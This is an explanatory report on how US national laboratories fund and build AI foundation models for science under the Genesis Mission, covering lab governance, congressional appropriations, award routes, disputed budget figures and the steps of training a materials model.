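# Federal funding for science foundation models and for AI safety, security and robustness at US national laboratories

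## The laboratories, the Genesis Mission and the two kinds of AI work

The US Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, whose work ranges from particle physics to nuclear weapons design. Since November 2025, much of their AI work has come under the Genesis Mission, a national programme that builds large AI models for science and engineering. Public money pays for the work, and technology companies contribute computing time and access to their own models. Some of the public money goes to making AI systems more capable, and some goes to checking that they are safe, secure and robust. The main questions are how much goes to the checking and who oversees it.

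A laboratory might, for example, use a model to predict how metal parts age inside a nuclear reactor. Over decades, neutrons knock atoms in the metal out of place, which can make it swell, harden and turn brittle. Testing a new alloy is slow because it requires irradiating samples first, so the laboratory trains the model on old test records and simulations. An engineer enters an alloy's composition, the temperature and the neutron dose, and the model estimates how tough the metal will be after thirty years. The engineer can use that estimate to choose an alloy or decide how long a part may stay in service.

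### Who owns the laboratories and who runs them

The government owns all 17 laboratories, and contractors run 16 of them. Each contractor is a university, a non-profit organisation or a company that exists to run the laboratory. The Department of Energy operates the National Energy Technology Laboratory itself, according to the department's *Office of Science Laboratories* page.

These 16 belong to a legal class known as federally funded research and development centres. Gallo (2026) explains in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a study for Congress's research service, that the contractor gets access to government data, staff and equipment beyond what a normal contract allows. In return, it must act in the public interest, avoid conflicts of interest and not use its privileged access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. Many federal limits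 on pay and hiring do not apply to contractors, which helps laboratories recruit AI researchers. Contracts run for up to five years, but the department can renew them repeatedly, and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964. Bennet (2026) reported in *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory* that in July 2026 the department gave another five years to the University of Chicago company that has run Argonne since 2006.

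Each laboratory also has a "steward", the office within the department responsible for it. The spending figures below are sums of the amounts Gallo lists for each laboratory.

| Steward | Laboratories | Federally funded research spending, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Science | Ames, Argonne, Brookhaven, Fermilab, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Princeton Plasma Physics, SLAC, Thomas Jefferson | $7.9 billion |
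| National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Sandia | $10.7 billion |
| Other Energy Department offices | Idaho, National Laboratory of the Rockies, Savannah River, National Energy Technology Laboratory | $2.7 billion, without the last |

The Office of Science pays for most of the department's basic research through six main programmes. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024) describes these programmes, which range from advanced computing to nuclear physics. The office's laboratories are comparatively open, and outside scientists come to use their large machines, such as particle accelerators and X-ray sources. NNSA is the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation, and its three laboratories exist mainly to support the weapons stockpile. These three spend more in total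 than the ten Office of Science laboratories, and much of their work is classified.

That difference affects whether outsiders can learn how well a model has done in testing. Scientists at an Office of Science laboratory can usually publish a model, its test results and sometimes its training data. If Los Alamos trained the reactor model on weapons data, outsiders might never see the tests. The split is not absolute, since Pacific Northwest also works for NNSA and the Department of Homeland Security.

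The Department of Energy keeps a field office beside each contractor-run laboratory, where federal employees oversee the contractor day to day. Once a year, the Office of Science grades the contractors at its ten laboratories on their scientific, technological, managerial and operational performance. The grades determine each contractor's fee and can add years to its contract, according to the department's *Office of Science National Laboratories* page.

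Since 2002 the department has relied increasingly on contractor assurance systems, in which the contractor collects information on its own performance and federal staff assess it instead of reviewing or approving individual activities. Gallo recounts two opposite complaints from 2013. The National Academy of Public Administration warned that the systems varied in maturity and that the department needed to verify that they could find problems before they occurred. Three think tanks, including the Heritage Foundation and the Center for American Progress, objected that hundreds of federal site staff were managing research by proxy. Both complaints have some merit. Los Alamos closed for seven months in 2004, at a cost of $370 million, after staff mishandled classified data and a laser partly blinded a student. Under the current arrangement, the contractor that trained the reactor model would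 probably also supply most of the evidence that it works.

The federal side now has fewer rules for the laboratories and fewer staff. In August 2026 the department cut requirements it considered outdated and duplicative from its laboratory operating directives, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Updates National Lab Operating Directives*. Government auditors found that NNSA's federal workforce fell from 1,991 to 1,755 between late 2024 and early 2026, according to Defense Daily's *GAO* article. Neither change bears directly on AI. The department says the new directives keep safety and security protections in place, and the staff count covers the whole agency, so it doesn't show how many people who supervise laboratories have left.

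### Why AI work goes to the laboratories

Training a large model takes computers that few institutions own. In slides from May 2026, Idaho National Laboratory put the combined power of the department's supercomputers at more than 4 zettaFLOPs, or four thousand billion billion calculations a second. The figure counts low-precision arithmetic, which suits AI training; many physics simulations need higher precision and run far slower. Still, it helps to run both kinds of work on the same machines, because a laboratory can simulate neutron damage in ten thousand hypothetical alloys and use the results to train the reactor model.

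The laboratories also hold measurements that nobody else has. One Genesis project aims to digitise eight decades of American nuclear research, much of which would be useful to the reactor model. Old records need a lot of work before a model can use them. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, told FedScoop in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that making data ready for AI is different from offering it for download. He said teams at the laboratories have prepared hundreds of datasets so far.

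The laboratories also employ people with security clearances. NNSA's nuclear complex has eight sites, including factories, and the Department of Defense lists Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia as NNSA's national security laboratories. Scientists there know which facts about nuclear materials are harmless and which would help someone build a weapon. University computer science departments and AI companies cannot easily hire people with that knowledge.

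### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 by Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). In it he compared the effort to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb and from which the laboratory system grew. The plan is to put federal scientific data, computers and instruments on one platform, train scientific models there, and build AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) that test hypotheses and automate research.

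The Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, is responsible for carrying out the Mission within the department. The president's science adviser provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies, around 15 of which have joined. Gil is the Mission's director, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) page, and Brian Spears is its technical director.

The Mission's best-known aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. This figure comes from the Department of Energy's announcement of the Mission, not from the executive order. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that in November 2026 Gil told an audience of laboratory and industry scientists that the country spends $1 trillion a year on research and development and that he wants twice as much from it. It adds that Gil and the laboratory directors declined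 to tie success to any single outcome. That is reasonable for a programme this broad, but it leaves no obvious way to measure the doubling.

The Mission has a few main parts:

- **National challenges.** The department announced 26 of these, such as designing materials to order, running autonomous laboratories and speeding up fusion energy. By October 2026 it had selected 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026).
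- **The American Science and Security Platform.** This is the shared system of computers, data, models, agents and laboratory instruments. It rests partly on the American Science Cloud, which hosts data and models, and on the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), the laboratories' joint project to build them.
- **The Genesis Mission Consortium.** About 70 outside organisations had joined by late November 2026.

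In July 2026 officials showed the Platform to a full hall in Washington in a pre-recorded video, which slightly disappointed some of the audience, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. A "Model Access Gateway" lets scientists choose an AI model and start using it without waiting for a purchase order. Gil says that money now limits the Mission, and Congress has not yet settled its fiscal 2027 funding. Zhang (2026) notes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil also disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis.

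By October 2026 the department was writing "Super Intelligence (SI)" in many places where it used to write "AI". Its October award announcement uses the phrase for tools that design enzymes and map geothermal reservoirs, so the phrase is best read as a new label for the same work.

### Capability work and assurance work

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The Department of Energy's *DOE is Advancing the AI Innovation Ecosystem* page defines it similarly and cites, as one example, models that Los Alamos is developing to study viral proteins and predict the properties of mutated ones. A science foundation model is one trained or adapted using scientific data: simulations, measurements, code and papers. The reactor model could start as a general model of metals and ceramics, which the laboratory then adapts using a much smaller set of irradiation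 tests.

Capability work is spending meant to make an AI system able to do more, such as buying processors, cleaning data and training the reactor model. Assurance work is spending meant to show or improve a system's safety, security or robustness, three terms that need separate definitions.

*Safety* is freedom from unacceptable harm caused by a system's behaviour or use. Suppose the reactor model predicts that a part will stay tough for thirty years, the engineer leaves it in place, and it cracks after twenty. The wrong prediction did damage only because someone acted on it, so the model's safety depends partly on the rules about who may rely on it and what they must check first. An accurate model can also be unsafe. Los Alamos is looking into guardrails for biosecurity research alongside its protein models, presumably because good predictions about viruses could also help someone who wants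 to cause harm.

*Security* is the protection of a system, its data and its weights against deliberate attack, theft or tampering. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model. A thief who took the reactor model's weights would get the benefit of decades of expensive tests. An intruder might instead alter the training records so that a weak alloy looks strong. That security failure would later cause a safety failure, probably without anyone noticing the connection.

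*Robustness* means that a model keeps performing correctly when inputs or conditions differ from those in training. If the reactor model was trained on common stainless steels and the engineer asks about an alloy with far more nickel, the answer may be badly wrong. It may also look like any other answer, with the same number of decimal places and no warning.

Capability and assurance work sometimes overlap. If the laboratory irradiates fifty samples of the new alloy and adds the results to the training data, the model can do more and is also more robust. Such work has to be classified by its purpose. Samples bought to extend the model's range count as capability work, and samples held back to find out where it fails count as assurance, but budgets rarely record purpose in that much detail. FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* quotes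 Gil as saying that the Mission has had a "red-team, blue-team element" from the start, in which teams simulate AI attacks on their own systems and then improve the defences. This is assurance work, but when it is built into every project, its cost may not be recorded separately.

The official documents give unequal weight to safety, security and robustness. The executive order covers security at length but does not contain the words "safety" or "robustness". The list of ModCon teams that the Department of Energy showed in March 2026 includes one for "Safety and Security" and another for model evaluation.

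### Three activities that people confuse

The laboratories do, or could do, three kinds of work that a newspaper might call "AI safety". Each has a different purpose, and funding for one does not pay for the others.

Assuring the laboratories' own models means checking whether the reactor model is accurate, whether it is secure, and whether it fails on unfamiliar alloys. This work includes model validation and reliability, which are among the tasks of the Mission consortium's working groups, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils Genesis Mission Consortium to spur partnerships*.

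Testing companies' models for national-security risks addresses a different concern: whether a widely available commercial system would help somebody make a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, or break into a computer network. Weapons scientists are useful in this testing because they can tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds impressive. A model that passes such a test may still reason incorrectly about neutron damage. Because laboratory scientists can now use commercial models through the Platform, the same model may need one test for the help it would give an attacker and another for the mistakes it makes when an engineer uses it.

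Using AI to make physical systems safer is a third activity, distinct from AI safety research. The largest award of July 2026, $60 million over three years, went to one of the Mission's challenges, "Delivering Nuclear Energy that is Faster, Safer, Cheaper". If the reactor model helps engineers replace a brittle part before it breaks, the reactor is safer, but the money that built the model is still capability funding. Measuring how often the model misses a brittle part would be assurance work. Reactor operators need this work more as they place more trust in the model, but a grant to build the model won't necessarily pay for it.

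A keyword count of the topics in the department's March 2026 call for proposals could easily mislead. Of the 21 topics, only the nuclear energy challenge has "safer" in its title. The one topic whose title plainly describes assurance work is "Cybersecurity for AI-driven Science Workflows", which a search for "safety" would miss.

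## How money reaches a laboratory AI project

Congress appropriates money to broad programmes inside the Department of Energy, such as advanced computing or nuclear physics, so a bill is unlikely to mention the reactor model. The officials who run those programmes decide how much to spend on AI, and scientists compete for a share. The Genesis Mission has no line of its own in the Office of Science's budget table. Its money comes mostly from the lines for existing programmes, with additions from several other places, so its total cost is hard to determine.

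### From authorisation to appropriation

An authorisation is a law that creates a programme and may set a spending ceiling, but normally provides no money. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* (2026), which defends the department's budget request, lists about a dozen such laws for the Office of Science. The latest dates from 2022, three years before the executive order that created the Genesis Mission. An executive order can direct how an agency uses its money but cannot provide any. The Mission therefore depends on the money Congress provides for research in general.

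An appropriation is the law that provides the money, and preparations for one start more than a year before anyone can spend it. In July 2026, for example, the White House told science agencies in a memorandum what to prioritise in their requests for fiscal 2028, which begins on 1 October 2027 (American Institute of Physics, *The Week of July 27, 2026*, 2026).

The President then sends Congress a budget request, which has no legal force. The fiscal 2027 request, which reached Congress on 3 April 2026, proposed $7.14 billion for the Office of Science, 13% less than the year before. Congress had just ignored a very similar request for fiscal 2026. The White House had asked for $7.09 billion, while the House proposed $8.4 billion and the Senate $8.25 billion, according to a comparison by the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

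The appropriations committee in each chamber then writes its own version of the Energy and Water Development bill, which pays for the laboratories as well as dams and waterways. The House committee approved its version in May 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) gives the date as 22 April, but that is probably a mistake, because AIP's *The Week of May 25, 2026* (2026) reported the vote as news from the previous week. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) posted its draft on 12 November.

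Neither version has gone any further. By the end of November the full House had passed three of the year's 12 spending bills and the Senate none, according to International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists the House's three as agriculture, military construction and veterans, and foreign affairs. So "the House bill" for the Energy Department in news stories is a bill that only a committee has approved.

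Alongside each bill, the committee publishes a report or an explanatory statement with detailed instructions to agencies. Agencies tend to follow these instructions, though they are not usually legally binding, because the same committee will write their next budget. For example, the House committee supported the Genesis Mission but wanted more detail on its costs and the infrastructure it needs, according to the American Geophysical Union's newsletter (AGU, 2026).

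The funding bill becomes law when both chambers agree on a text and the President signs it, often after the fiscal year has started. In the previous cycle, the House committee approved its bill in July 2025, the full House passed it in September and the Senate committee's majority issued a draft report in late November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* study for that year. The President signed the final bill on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year it funded.

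### The stopgap that expires on 11 December

Until Congress passes full-year appropriations, a continuing resolution keeps agencies running, generally at the previous year's rate. President Trump signed the current one on 2 September 2026, and it expires at midnight on 11 December. Congress had not replaced it by 3 December. The Business Times' *Shutdown talks pick up as Democrats press to limit military action* reported that negotiators were close to agreeing on an extension into late March, and that the main obstacle was the war in Iran. Tom Cole, chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, still preferred a package lasting until the fiscal year ends on 30 September.

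Few people expect the regular bills to pass in time. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, as saying he heard nobody talking about finishing them. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, so a short extension would leave the final decision on Genesis money to the new Congress.

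A stopgap affects new work more than existing work. Agencies generally cannot start new programmes under one unless Congress grants a specific exception, known as an "anomaly". They also often slow hiring and awards because they don't know how much money they will have for the full year. Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* describes both effects. A laboratory that already has money for the reactor model can keep training it, but a team seeking money for a second model may wait months for the call for proposals.

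If Congress does not reach a funding agreement, funding will lapse on 12 December, for the third time in 2026. A laboratory could probably keep working for a while on money it has already received, because nearly all of the Office of Science's appropriation remains available until it is spent.

### The totals for three years

| Fiscal year | Stage | Office of Science | Office of AI and Quantum |
|---|---|---|---|
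| 2025 | Enacted | $8.24 billion | Did not yet exist |
| 2026 | Enacted | $8.25 billion | Nothing |
| 2027 | President's request | $7.14 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 2027 | House committee bill | $8.53 billion | Nothing |
| 2027 | Stopgap to 11 December | 2026 rate | Nothing |

Some sources put the 2026 figure at $8.4 billion because they include about $150 million from the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021. The $8.25 billion in the department's justification excludes this money, according to a note in that document. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Bill Summary* uses $8.4 billion and calls all of it "new directed funding", although part of it came from the 2021 law.

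Every comparison with 2027 depends on which 2026 baseline is used. The House Appropriations Committee describes its bill as $125 million above 2026, while the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* describes the same bill as $275 million above 2026. The President's proposed cut is 13% from the lower baseline and 15% from the higher one.

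Whether the House bill increases funding for the department's energy programmes as a whole depends on the baseline. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *House Appropriations Committee Passes FY2027 Dept of Energy Funding Bill* reports that new money would rise from $15.1 billion to $15.5 billion. But Congress also moved $1.5 billion of infrastructure money into these programmes in 2026, and the House committee proposes to move only $210 million from previous years in 2027. With these transfers included, the total would fall from $16.6 billion to $15.7 billion.

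The 2025 figure is also incomplete. According to the department's note, it excludes "artificial intelligence supplement funding", probably money from the 2025 reconciliation law discussed below. Subtracting one year's Office of Science total from the next will therefore miss some of the growth in AI spending.

NNSA's three laboratories get most of their money through separate accounts in the same bill. In 2026 Congress gave NNSA $20.4 billion for weapons activities, including $866 million for Advanced Simulation and Computing, which pays for weapons simulations and the supercomputers that run them. For 2027 the White House wants $27.4 billion for weapons activities, and the House committee would provide $22.1 billion. The Senate draft would give the whole department $54.2 billion, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House*. That is almost $4 billion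 more than the House committee's bill, and some of the difference is for NNSA.

### The office that Congress declined to fund

The White House's largest request specifically for the Genesis Mission was $1.2 billion for an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum. The Energy Department created this office in late 2025, outside the Office of Science, to run the Mission. Most of the money would have gone to computers. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) identified three machines, Lux, Equinox and Solstice, at Oak Ridge and Argonne. The request covered operating them, improving the laboratories to house them, and some work on quantum computing.

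The White House proposed to pay for this with uncommitted money that Congress had set aside in the infrastructure law for hydrogen hubs, which are regional networks for making and using hydrogen fuel. Because the White House did not ask Congress for new money, the $1.2 billion does not appear in the department's headline total.

Both chambers rejected the request. The House committee left out the transfer, along with a much larger $3.5 billion transfer for coal, gas, nuclear and other power plants. Both transfers would have drawn on the same infrastructure money, so the committee may have objected to the source as much as to the purpose. It also refused to fund a small new Office of Fusion, which suggests it was somewhat reluctant to pay for new offices in general.

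The chapter on the new office in the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* shows the $1.2 billion request as a single line and assigns all of it to "Washington Headquarters", although the machines are in Illinois and Tennessee. A member of Congress could not tell from it what each computer would cost, or how much was for equipment and how much for electricity and staff.

The refusal leaves Genesis without large dedicated funding, but the programme continues. In April 2026 Hal Finkel, the acting head of advanced computing at the Office of Science, and Bindu Nair, the head of Basic Energy Sciences there, were leading its main components. Advanced computing and Basic Energy Sciences have their own appropriations. The House committee says its bill increases support for computing and AI, including Genesis.

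The Senate draft instead recommends a total ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three Energy Department offices, according to FedScoop. A ceiling limits what the department may spend on that work, but does not necessarily add money to the offices that must pay for it. The $1.2 billion request was mainly for supercomputers, and the White House expected other programmes to pay for Genesis research as well, so the Senate figure is not a reduced version of that request.

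### From a programme office to an award

After the President signs an appropriation, the White House budget office has to release the money to the department, which can take time. The department then divides it among programmes in the amounts Congress set. In 2026 the Office of Science had $1.12 billion for advanced computing, $2.53 billion for Basic Energy Sciences (which covers materials and chemistry), and $866 million for nuclear physics. Officials can move money more freely within a programme than between programmes.

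Several offices could fund the reactor model. Basic Energy Sciences might pay for it as materials research, and advanced computing might pay for the training methods. The department's nuclear energy office, which is separate from the Office of Science, could also be interested. A team that wants to build the model needs to find an official in one of these offices who has money and considers the problem part of their job.

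Usually the programme office publishes a call for proposals, which sets the topics, the size of the awards and who may apply. In a process called merit review, outside scientists judge whether each proposal's idea is good, its method sound, its team competent and its budget reasonable. Officials then choose the winners, weighing the reviewers' opinions against the programme's needs.

The last step depends on who wins the award. A university or company normally receives a grant or a similar agreement. For a laboratory, the department can usually add the work and the money to its existing operating contract with the contractor, without negotiating a new one. When a laboratory leads a team, some of the money may go to universities and companies, so the size of an award doesn't show how much stays at the laboratory.

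In December 2025 the department announced its first large set of Genesis awards, worth $320 million. Zhang (2025) reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* that most of the projects were at national laboratories and that Argonne would receive $30 million for ModCon. By April 2026 the department had also announced $40 million for the American Science Cloud. These awards paid mainly for the shared platform that later projects would use.

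In March 2026 the department issued a $293 million funding call for the research challenges, open to teams from laboratories, universities and companies (Liu, 2026, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). Small awards offered $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and large ones offered $6 million to $15 million over three years, according to *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research*, a blog post by Granted AI, a company that sells services to grant applicants.

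In July the department announced 278 projects involving 342 institutions, including 16 of the 17 national laboratories, 142 universities and 157 companies. Laboratories lead 87 of the projects. Pacific Northwest leads 16 and takes part in 26 others. By October the first-year total had reached 297 projects.

Most of these projects must be small. According to AIP, the $60 million nuclear energy award made up about a fifth of the July total, which implies a total of about $300 million. That leaves about $240 million for the other 277 projects, or a little under $900,000 each on average. If a few of those awards are large, the typical one is smaller than that. The nuclear award is four times the upper limit given on Granted AI's blog, so either the department made an exception or the blog is wrong.

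With $750,000 over nine months, the reactor team could pay a few people to clean up old test records and adapt an existing model. The team would probably need a large award to irradiate new samples to find out where the model fails, because that takes longer and costs more.

### Money that takes other routes

A laboratory can also start a project without a call for proposals. The department lets it spend a limited share of its budget on research it chooses itself, called "laboratory-directed research and development". The laboratory raises this money through a charge on its other work. A team could use it to build a rough first version of the reactor model, and use the results to compete for a larger award. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, lists these funds as one source of Genesis money, alongside the department's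 regular appropriations.

Other agencies can also pay a laboratory to work for them. They use their own appropriations, which are often in a different bill written by a different subcommittee. For instance, the Navy could pay a laboratory to adapt the reactor model for submarines. A count of Energy Department appropriations would miss such a project, even if it used the same scientists and computers.

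A third source is the reconciliation law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain budget laws by a simple majority, and this law provided some money directly, outside the annual spending bills. NNSA received $3.9 billion, which it can use until fiscal 2029. The Institute for Progress reports that some Genesis money comes from the same law. This funding isn't renewed each year, so annual appropriations have to cover any work that continues after the department has spent it.

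Companies contribute mostly in kind. Google, for example, promised $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the small pieces of text by which companies bill for the use of their models. In July 2026 Darío Gil put contributions from members of the Genesis Mission Consortium at over $800 million. By late November industry partners had committed $2.5 billion to the wider initiative in computing time, access to models, tokens and other help.

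These contributions help with only some tasks. The reactor team could use tokens to have a commercial model read thousands of old test reports and extract the measurements, but not to pay a metallurgist or irradiate steel. The dollar value is also uncertain. If a company values its gift at customer prices, the figure may be far above what the gift costs the company, and it may also exceed what the laboratory would have chosen to spend.

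### Why the large totals do not add up

Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to Genesis. Adding this to the Energy Department's awards and industry's $2.5 billion would not give a meaningful total, because the three sums cover different periods and some of the money may appear in more than one of them.

Much of the agencies' money is still only planned. At the July summit, the Department of Defense said it was on track to commit over $200 million from fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion from fiscal 2027, but Congress has not yet passed the 2027 appropriations. NASA's administrator estimated that NASA would contribute over $100 million over the next few years. The December and July awards, by contrast, came from money that the Energy Department could already commit.

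Some money may also be counted twice. If the Energy Department is one of the agencies behind the $5 billion, that total could include its own awards. An agency might also count research that it would have funded anyway and now describes as part of Genesis. The number of agencies is also unclear. FedScoop reported around 15 in November, while AIP reported in July that the initiative would span 20.

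The news article *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) added to the confusion by describing the $5 billion as though it paid for the 278 projects. That would average about $18 million per project, but the July awards averaged closer to $1 million.

The smaller figures, $320 million in December 2025 and about $300 million in July 2026, are therefore the most useful for understanding laboratory funding. They count money the department awarded to identified projects, but they don't give an annual budget because some of the July projects last nine months and others three years.

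### Does Genesis take money from other science?

Some scientists fear that the Mission is growing at the expense of ordinary research. The Office of Science's budget barely changed between 2025 and 2026, yet the department found several hundred million dollars for Genesis. Some of that money came from the side routes, but the Institute for Progress reports that most came from regular appropriations or laboratory-directed funds. If a fixed budget has to cover a new programme, it seems other work must shrink.

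The Congressional Research Service and Zhang both trace the $1.2 billion for the AI and Quantum office in the 2027 request to infrastructure-law money. The House Science Committee's overview instead describes it as a reallocation from the Office of Science, a form of the complaint that is partly mistaken. The sums do look like a swap, since the request would also cut the Office of Science by $1.11 billion. But the infrastructure-law account is more convincing because it identifies where the department would get the $1.2 billion. Congress could have funded the new office without cutting science, or the reverse.

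The request still favours AI over other research. It would cut advanced computing by only 1%, compared with 54% for biological and environmental research. Some of the remaining environmental modelling would focus on using AI and working with Genesis. Within advanced computing, the department proposed less money for mathematics and computing research, explaining that consolidating "several core research efforts" would allow more investment in AI, quantum science and supercomputers. The department came close to admitting that it would reduce one kind of research to make room for another, but Congress has not accepted the plan.

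Almeida (2026) made a more serious allegation on Granted AI's blog, claiming that the department was redirecting money that Congress had already provided. According to Almeida, nuclear physicists at the laboratories learned in March that their programme budgets for fiscal 2026 would fall by roughly a third because the money was going to Genesis. Granted AI sells services to grant applicants and could benefit from their worry about cuts, so the claim needs better evidence.

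The public budget table doesn't show whether Almeida is right. Total funding for nuclear physics rose from $826 million in 2025 to $866 million in 2026, but the increase went to building a new particle collider at Brookhaven. The line that covers research and the running of existing machines fell slightly, from $716 million to $711 million. Officials could cut traditional grants within that line and spend the savings on AI projects in nuclear physics without changing either total.

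Gil disputes the reports of diversion, as Zhang recorded in November. According to Semafor's *US top fusion CEO says Washington losing race to China* (2026), he had defended the proposed cuts in April, arguing that they would not derail American work on advanced technology, because AI makes research more efficient and private investors are filling the gap. He added that the budget for Genesis would grow.

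The April argument is stronger for some fields than for others. Investors may well fund fusion companies or AI that designs new materials. They have much less reason to fund measurements of the atmosphere or the structure of the atomic nucleus, because nobody can sell those measurements. Even if AI makes research more efficient, it still needs new measurements to learn from. The reactor model, for example, would be of little use without decades of funded irradiation tests.

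Gil's November denial may be correct in a narrow sense. The Institute for Progress notes that Genesis money also supports work that the Office of Science was already funding. If a laboratory was building a materials model in 2024 and the department now calls it a Genesis project, the Mission's budget looks larger but no other scientist has lost funding. Scientists do lose funding when a programme manager lets a grant for an experiment end and gives the money to an AI team. Both may be happening, and the published totals do not separate them.

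Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, told Liu that he welcomed the $293 million call but worried about the proposed 55% cut to the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's university research. He argued that Genesis cannot replace the breadth of research the foundation supports, because future advances in AI may come from biologists and mathematicians as well as AI specialists. The foundation received about $8.8 billion in 2026, and the White House requested $4 billion for 2027, a reduction of $4.8 billion, or about 16 times the size of the call.

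To settle the dispute inside the Energy Department, officials would need to publish what each programme spends on Genesis every year and what it spent the same money on before. The House committee's request for more detail on costs might produce the first figure. The Senate's proposed ceiling on "Genesis-related" work could also help, because the department would have to define that category and add up its spending to stay under the limit.

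## How laboratories build foundation models for science

Once funded, the reactor team has to clean its data, convert the data into numbers a neural network can use, train or obtain a general model, adapt that model to irradiated alloys, and connect it to simulators and instruments. Few teams do all of this alone. Another group has often already trained the general model, and two shared Genesis projects, ModCon and the American Science Cloud, supply many of the tools.

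A Genesis project at Argonne National Laboratory resembles this example. It uses AI to study how neutron radiation degrades the materials in fusion reactors, according to the laboratory's *Argonne receives DOE funding to advance AI for science*.

### Cleaning the data

The American Science Cloud's *Webinar Q&A* defines "AI-ready" data as cleaned, validated, machine-readable and described in enough detail for someone to train a model on them. Under ModCon's more practical working definition, a programmer should be able to load the dataset with one command.

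Old records have flaws that only a specialist would notice. A report on irradiated steel might give temperatures in Fahrenheit, identify the alloy by a trade name and leave out the energy of the neutrons. A metallurgist then has to work out the missing facts or discard the test. The Genesis data teams therefore want a short "data card" for every dataset and a longer datasheet for the most valuable ones. People write the datasheets, because much of what belongs in them is knowledge that scientists never wrote down.

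New instruments have the opposite problem of producing too much data. The X-ray laser at SLAC in California can fire up to a million pulses and produce up to 40 terabytes of data a second, according to AZoM's *DOE Genesis Mission Accelerates Scientific Breakthroughs Using Artificial Intelligence*. Software has to reduce the data before anyone can train a model on it.

Simulated data are cleaner but take a lot of computing to produce. Berkeley Lab and Meta used about six billion processor-hours to create Open Molecules 2025, a collection of more than 100 million simulated molecular structures.

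Staff time is often the scarcest resource, so ModCon is building AI agents that do some of the data cleaning. When ModCon asked its model teams which tasks most needed AI research, seven named fast substitutes for simulations and four named data extraction and cleaning, according to the Department of Energy's *What is ModCon?* (2026). ModCon's staff expect data cleaning to become more important as teams gain experience. That seems likely, since a team may not know how much cleaning its data need until it tries to use them.

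### Turning measurements into model inputs

A neural network works on lists of numbers, so the team has to decide how to represent each kind of data:

- **Text** becomes tokens, which the model converts into numbers.
- **Images and physical fields**, such as a weather map or the temperature across a plasma, become small square patches.
- **Meshes**, which engineers use to divide a part into thousands of irregular cells, become graphs. Each cell is a point that carries values such as temperature and stress, and lines connect it to its neighbours.
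- **Molecules** become strings of letters or graphs of atoms and their positions.

The reactor model might take an alloy's composition as a list of percentages, microscope images of the metal as patches, and the temperature and neutron dose as two more numbers.

This step uses little computing, but it determines how much the later steps need. If the team halves the width of each patch, it gets four times as many patches. A standard transformer, the design behind most large models, compares every patch with every other, so the number of comparisons rises sixteenfold. Larger patches need less computing but can blur a crack one pixel wide. Choosing a good patch size takes people who understand both the metal and the software.

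### Training the general model

In self-supervised training, the computer hides part of the data and adjusts the model until it predicts the hidden part well. A language model predicts the next token in a text, and a weather model might predict the state of the atmosphere six hours later. The hidden data serve as the right answers, so nobody has to label millions of examples by hand. Models of molecules often learn instead from energies and forces that a simulation has calculated, so their training is not strictly self-supervised.

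A language model is trained to minimise the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* calculations, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 8.4 × 10²² calculations.

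Aurora, Argonne's largest supercomputer, has sustained about 10¹⁹ low-precision calculations a second in its best AI runs. At that speed, the whole machine would finish the training run in a little over two hours. Real projects take far longer because they get only part of the machine and use it less efficiently. Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the data would take a hundred times the computing, or about ten days on the whole machine at full speed. ModCon is preparing guidance on "scaling laws", which teams can use to predict from small runs whether a larger one is worth doing.

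General training can reduce the training a model needs for later tasks. The Department of Energy's *Advances In AI for Science* reports that laboratory researchers built LUMINA, a foundation model of electricity grids, and found that general training let it reach equally workable solutions on large grids with 83.6% fewer training steps. The general training itself takes computing time, so the saving matters most when many teams reuse the same model.

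### Adapting it to a task

The reactor team would next "fine-tune" a general materials model by continuing its training on results from irradiation tests. This uses far less computing than training the general model, so the tests are likely to be the main expense.

Retrieval is cheaper and leaves the model unchanged. Software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to a language model with the question. This works well for finding an old test report, but it does not teach the model to predict the toughness of an alloy that nobody has tested.

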